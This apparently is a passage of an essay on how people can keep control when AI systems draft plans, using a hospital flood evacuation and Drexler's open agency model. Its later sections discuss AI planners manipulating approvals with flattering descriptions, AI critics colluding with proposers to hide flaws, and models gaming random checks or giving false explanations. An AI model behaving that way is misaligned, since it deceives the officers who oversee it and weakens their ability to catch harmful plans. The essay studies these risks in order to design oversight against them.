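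Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes a version for engineers. A person explains in ordinary language what to build. Software turns the explanation into formal objectives and limits, then generates, simulates and scores designs. The person looks at the results and refines the request. Drexler regards this guidance as part of the design work, not a delay, because the point of a design is to give people what they want.

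The weakness is that a planner can sacrifice anything nobody told it to protect. Suppose the officer asks for the fastest evacuation that gives every ventilated patient a vehicle with power. The planner may save 20 minutes by giving the drivers no breaks. The officer forbids that, and the next plan saves time by sending patients without their medical notes. If each careful review takes 15 minutes, finding 12 forgotten limits this way takes three hours, as long as the officer might have spent writing a full draft. The officer also has to notice each problem in a finished plan, and could miss some. Most of the pilots who set limits and asked the computer for a route accepted one that ran close to a storm.

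Drexler suggests training AI models to predict what people would approve of, so they can supply the usual limits by default and ask about the rest. That would catch the missing breaks, but the AI would then help decide what counts as a good plan as well as how to achieve it.

### Sketching part of the plan

Grover and colleagues built RADAR for a fire chief who has to send engines, ambulances and rescuers to a burning building. The chief picks a goal and starts listing steps, and RADAR shows the chief events that every successful plan must include. A validation program then checks that each step is possible when its turn comes. For example, an ambulance can't go to the fire unless it is free and a road connects it to the site.

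If the steps don't work, the chief can press a button marked "Fix". RADAR keeps the chief's steps in their original order and inserts whatever is missing between them. Another button, "Suggest", completes the plan. RADAR can also work out what one of the chief's own steps costs:

extra cost of a step = cost of the best plan that includes it − cost of the best plan overall

If an officer planned an 11-hour evacuation by road when trains would take eight hours, this calculation would show that a plan three hours faster exists, without revealing that it uses trains.

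Because fire chiefs are hard to recruit, Grover and colleagues tested the method on 56 students, using a similar program for planning a university degree. Each student had 20 minutes to plan courses, a committee and a thesis for an invented student, then repeated the task for a second one. One group could learn only whether a plan met the rules. The other groups also got validation (an explanation of what was wrong), suggestions, or both.

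Only the students with both tools were significantly faster than the group with neither. The groups had 13 to 15 members, so the experiment could easily have missed a smaller benefit from one tool alone. It measured speed and satisfaction but not whether the plans were better. Students who could request suggestions did so about four times and then deleted many of the courses the planner had added. Grover and colleagues conclude that the planner's suggestions did not reflect preferences nobody had stated.

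The deletions suggest that the students were still judging each step, which is encouraging. But students know a lot about choosing courses and lose little by deleting one. An officer who sketches six steps may not read all 60 that the AI adds, and those 60 are the AI's proposals even though the officer started the plan. The officer should therefore sketch the steps that are hardest to check.

### Writing separate drafts

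A person and an AI system can each write a full plan without seeing the other's, and the person then compares the two. This takes the person longer than drafting a plan and reading a critique of it, so it doesn't save time. A hospital would choose it to get better plans or to learn about both planners from the comparison. Physicians have improved their answers by comparing them with an AI's.

One thing it reveals is roughly how many problems both authors missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching and marking some, releasing them, and counting how many of a second catch carry marks. The same arithmetic works for hazards. If the officer lists *a* hazards, the AI lists *b*, and *m* appear on both lists, then

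estimated total = a × b ÷ m

Suppose the officer lists 12 hazards on the evacuation route, the AI lists 15, and nine are on both lists. The estimated total is 20, and together they have found 18, so about two probably remain, and someone should drive the route before the convoys do. An ordinary critique can't provide this estimate because the critic has read the officer's list and so isn't working independently.

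The estimate is too low if some hazards are hard for both the officer and the AI to see. If neither has heard that a bridge is weak, their agreement will make the route look safer than it is. Comparing plans also fails if the officer abandons a sound plan for a more polished one, as some soldiers who used Weasel seem to have done.

### The open agency model

In *The Open Agency Model*, Drexler has AI write the plans, while people set the goal and choose which plan to use. He contrasts this with a single powerful agent that sets its own goals, plans in private and acts on those plans.

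At the hospital, the officer would write a request that states the goal, the deadline and the limits, perhaps with a rough sketch. Several AI models would each return different plans, and other AI models would look for faults in them and compare their costs and risks. The officer would then pick one, ask for more or reject them all. Separate systems and people would carry out the chosen plan in small steps, each with its own budget and deadline, while monitors report problems so that the officer can revise the plan.

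Drexler gives two main reasons for having AI propose plans. First, generative models are good at producing many different answers to one request, and people discard most of them, as they do with computer-generated pictures. Second, a model doesn't need goals of its own to write a plan, as Drexler also argues in *The Platform*. The goal comes from the request, and the plan has no effect until somebody adopts it.

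An AI that writes the best plans might also choose best between them, so keeping the choice for people needs a separate argument. Drexler replies that a system able to make excellent decisions can also offer excellent options, so people lose little by choosing for themselves, at least in strategic decisions, where quality matters more than speed. He accepts that competition will push people to hand over fast decisions, such as steering a missile. Having AI propose and people choose suits slower projects that need many skills, such as building a factory or developing a drug. An evacuation planned two days ahead is closer to these projects than to steering a missile.

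At the review speed measured in GDPval, assessing four full alternatives takes longer than doing the job by hand. The officer therefore saves time only by reading one or two plans closely and relying on the AI critics to reject the others, which gives those critics a lot of influence over the result.

#### Advice that doesn't try to persuade

A planner that learns from results may also learn to sell its plans. Suppose plan A would save two hours and an honest description gives it a 60% chance of acceptance. Plan B would save only 1.5 hours, but a flattering description raises its chance to 90%. The expected savings are

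A: 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 hours

B: 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35 hours

A planner rewarded for the hours its plan actually saves would offer plan B and make it sound better than it is. Drexler proposes rewarding the planner for how well a plan would work *if* people accepted it. Plan A then scores 2 and plan B scores 1.5, and the planner gains nothing by persuading people to accept either one.

This is hard to do. If the hospital scores only the plans its officers accept, the planner can raise its average by persuading them to reject plans on difficult days. The hospital would have to score rejected plans too, probably in a simulation. Drexler also warns that developers who compete for customers may sell the most appealing advice instead of the most useful.

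#### Preventing collusion

AI critics offer no protection if they collude with the proposers to hide flaws in the plans. Drexler proposes arranging the systems so that collusion is difficult, and *Reframing Superintelligence* lists conditions that make collusion easier or harder.

| Helps AI systems collude | Hinders it | What the hospital could do |
|---|---|---|
| There are few of them | There are many | Use several proposers and several critics |
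| Collusion works even if some refuse | One refusal ruins it | Let any critic bring a fault to the officer |
| They have similar histories and aims | They have different training and opposed aims | Buy from different developers, and reward critics for real faults |
| They meet repeatedly and see one another's actions | Each decides once, mostly unobserved | Start every critic with no memory of earlier plans |
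| They all know these circumstances | Each knows only part | Give each critic only the facts its job requires |

Drexler's later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, adds limits on communication between the systems. A careful buyer might take most of these measures anyway, since different proposers offer more ideas and different critics find more faults.

Very intelligent systems might be able to collude without communicating, because each could work out that the others would gain from keeping quiet, and keep quiet too. Drexler replies that systems clever enough to reason this way would also realise that some of the others have opposed aims and would expose them. That is plausible if the opposed systems exist. Drexler shows how to make collusion difficult, but not that any particular set of models meets the conditions for doing so.

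AI critics can also fail together without colluding. If each critic misses 20% of dangerous plans and their mistakes are independent, five critics would all miss only 0.03% of those plans. But if half of each critic's misses come from a blind spot they all share, all five would miss about 10%, and adding another 50 critics would hardly help. Shared blind spots are likely because developers train their models on much of the same text.

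False alarms cause a further problem. If each critic independently objects to 10% of sound plans, five critics will raise at least one objection to 41% of them. The officer will get used to lone objections being wrong, but a lone objection is also what the officer would see in a real conspiracy with one honest critic.

#### Soares's objection and Drexler's reply

In July 2022, before the post on open agencies appeared, Nate Soares of MIRI criticised Drexler's earlier idea of dividing AI into separate services, each too narrow to be dangerous. Soares argued that either the separate systems would lack "the heart of intelligence" and be too weak to matter, or one of them would contain enough of it to bring back the whole problem of making a powerful AI safe. He also expected undivided systems to become dangerous before people using divided ones could prevent it. Soares called his target an "imaginary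 Eric" and warned that he might be misrepresenting the real one.

In the open agency model, the proposer could easily be the component with the dangerous ability. A system that can plan a city's evacuation needs knowledge of roads, crowds and what officials will agree to, and it could use that same knowledge to do harm.

Drexler replies in *All of Eric Drexler's Comments + Replies* that the objection confuses the services idea with the argument about collusion, which doesn't assume "that intelligence must be limited". The open agency post notes that dividing the roles doesn't limit the models' ability, and that very capable models could fill all of them. Drexler therefore accepts that a component may be dangerous in itself, so safety has to come from the other components, from limits on budget and time, and from people's power to refuse.

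The reply answers the charge that divided systems must be weak, but leaves open whether a brilliant proposer could write a plan whose harm neither the critics nor the people would notice. A critic might have to be nearly as capable as the proposer to notice it, and the hospital would then depend on two dangerous systems not cooperating. Human drafting with a tightly limited critic avoids this, because what people write limits the risk. The open agency model has no such limit, and if every plan on the shortlist has the same hidden flaw, even a perfect chooser can only reject them all.

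Drexler's position is stronger for plans that people can follow from beginning to end, such as an evacuation. A plan to redesign a national power grid or train a more capable AI might cause harm years later through effects nobody traced, so Soares's doubt is harder to dismiss for such plans.

### Drafting only the grave cases and a sample

Most of a hospital's plans are routine, such as moving a stable patient to another ward. The hospital could have people draft the plans that might cause grave or irreversible harm and let AI draft the rest. People would also draft a few of the routine plans, picked at random, to compare with the AI's versions.

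Suppose a hospital needs 1,000 plans a year, of which 20 are grave. It samples 5% of the other 980, or 49. Each human draft takes 21 minutes, including the AI's critique. Comparing a sampled draft with the AI's version takes 15 minutes, and a quick check of each remaining plan takes two.

| Work | Plans | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting grave plans | 20 | 7 |
| Drafting and comparing sampled plans | 49 | 29 |
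| Quickly checking the rest | 931 | 31 |
| Total | 1,000 | 67 |

Drafting all 1,000 would take 350 hours, so this arrangement needs about a fifth of the human time. It also gives officers regular practice at drafting, which they may need when the AI system is unavailable.

The hospital should draw the sample after the AI has written its plans, so that the AI can't take special care over the ones that will be checked. The officers should draft their own plans before they see the AI's. If one AI plan in 50 has a flaw that the comparison would reveal, a sample of 49 plans has a 63% chance of including at least one. If the rate is one in 10,000, the chance is about 0.5%. Random sampling can find common faults but will probably miss rare disasters, so people still draft the high-stakes plans themselves.

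This arrangement depends on sorting the plans correctly. A plan to move one patient looks routine unless the patient is on a ventilator and the lift is unreliable. If the AI does the sorting, it decides which of its own plans need no human draft. The hospital could instead have people define which plans are grave, such as any that involve a ventilator or extend beyond the building, and treat every doubtful case as grave.

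### When checking can replace writing

People can stay in charge by reviewing plans instead of writing them when checking a plan is much easier than making it and the reviewer can see why the planner chose it. Timetables often meet the first condition. Twelve wards can leave a hospital in 479,001,600 different orders, and finding a good one may take a long search, but checking one takes only 12 steps, one for each ward. Similarly, RADAR's validation program only has to go through the plan once, while Grover and colleagues warn that finding the best plan can be too slow in complicated situations.

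But such a check shows only that the plan works, for example that the last convoy leaves before the road floods. To confirm that no better plan exists, the reviewer would have to rule out the other 479,001,599, which is not generally possible. When a merely adequate plan would lead to deaths that a better one could prevent, the officer needs rival plans to compare it with.

A check also misses errors that depend on facts the checker lacks. RADAR's validator tests steps against its own description of the world, so it would approve sending a convoy over a weak bridge if that description had no weight limits. When most of the planning work is finding such facts, by phoning engineers or visiting the site, a proper review takes about as long as drafting the plan.

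The second condition matters because many plans may pass every check. If 1,000 evacuation plans pass all the officer's tests, a planner with wrong aims can choose the one that best serves those aims. Its reasons for preferring that plan could reveal the problem. Drexler points out that plans in an open agency have to be written down so other systems can carry them out, and he recommends rejecting any that are poorly explained.

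RADAR explains a plan by listing where its description of the world differs from the user's. In one example, its plan alerts a station's fire chief before sending either rescuers or large engines. The commander thinks neither alert is necessary and asks why. After seeing the two rules behind the plan, the commander accepts the one for rescuers and rejects the one for engines, and RADAR makes a new plan. Explanations only help if people read them, though, and the students who had suggestions and explanations but no validation asked for an explanation 0.14 times on average, compared with 0.91 times for those who also had validation.

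A language model's explanation may also differ from the real reason for its choice. The officer can test the explanation by changing a fact and requesting a new plan. For example, if the explanation for avoiding the north road was flooding, the officer can specify that the road will stay dry. If the new plan still avoids the road, the explanation was wrong or incomplete.

In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that let people oversee frontier models are weakening. A hospital whose staff now review AI plans instead of drafting their own should therefore repeat tests like this one whenever it adopts a new model, even if the new model writes better plans.

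### Planning the flood evacuation

An officer can choose an arrangement for each part of a plan by asking four questions about that part. An officer who used one arrangement for the whole plan would either waste time on the meals or take too little care over the bridge.

1. Is there time for a careful review? If not, follow something people approved in advance.
2. Could a mistake do grave harm, or harm that nobody can undo? If not, let the AI write this part, check it quickly and include it in the random sample.
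3. Can a reviewer check everything important in less time than drafting would take, and see why the planner chose this plan? If so, let several AI models propose, have independent AI critics review, and let a person choose.
4. If not, is there time for a person to write the parts that are hard to check? If so, a person should write them and a planner can complete the rest. If not, choose a more cautious goal that leaves room to change course.

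Suppose the hospital has 48 hours' warning of the flood and moving everyone takes 27. That leaves 21 hours, or 15 with a six-hour safety margin, so the officer has time to draft the plan by hand.

| Part of the plan | Grave or irreversible? | Easy to check? | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is too frail to move | Yes | No, it depends on medical judgement and the patients' wishes | Doctors, with patients and families |
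| Which wards go first, and by which road | Yes | Only partly, because someone has to ask about the bridge | The officer sketches it and a planner completes it |
| The convoy timetable | Yes | Yes, software can find every clash | AI models propose, AI critics review and the officer chooses |
| Meals, blankets and luggage | No | Yes | AI, with a quick check |
| What to do if the bridge closes | Yes | Not during the evacuation | The officer approves other routes beforehand, and software picks one |

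If the sketch takes 40 minutes and the officer reads three timetables for 15 minutes each, together they take 85 minutes, compared with perhaps three hours for a full draft. The officer still has to phone an engineer about the bridge under any arrangement.

Approving the other routes in advance follows Drexler's point that planners have revised nuclear strategy over decades, even though it allows for a swift response.

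A 27-hour evacuation is impossible with only three hours' warning, and the fourth question leads to a more cautious goal. Staff could move patients from the ground floor to the upper floors, then bring them down or take them out by boat once the danger is clearer. An AI system could work out the order in which to move them in seconds. The officer would have time to check whether the upper floors will still have power for the ventilators when the basement floods, because a mistake about that is the one most likely to kill someone.
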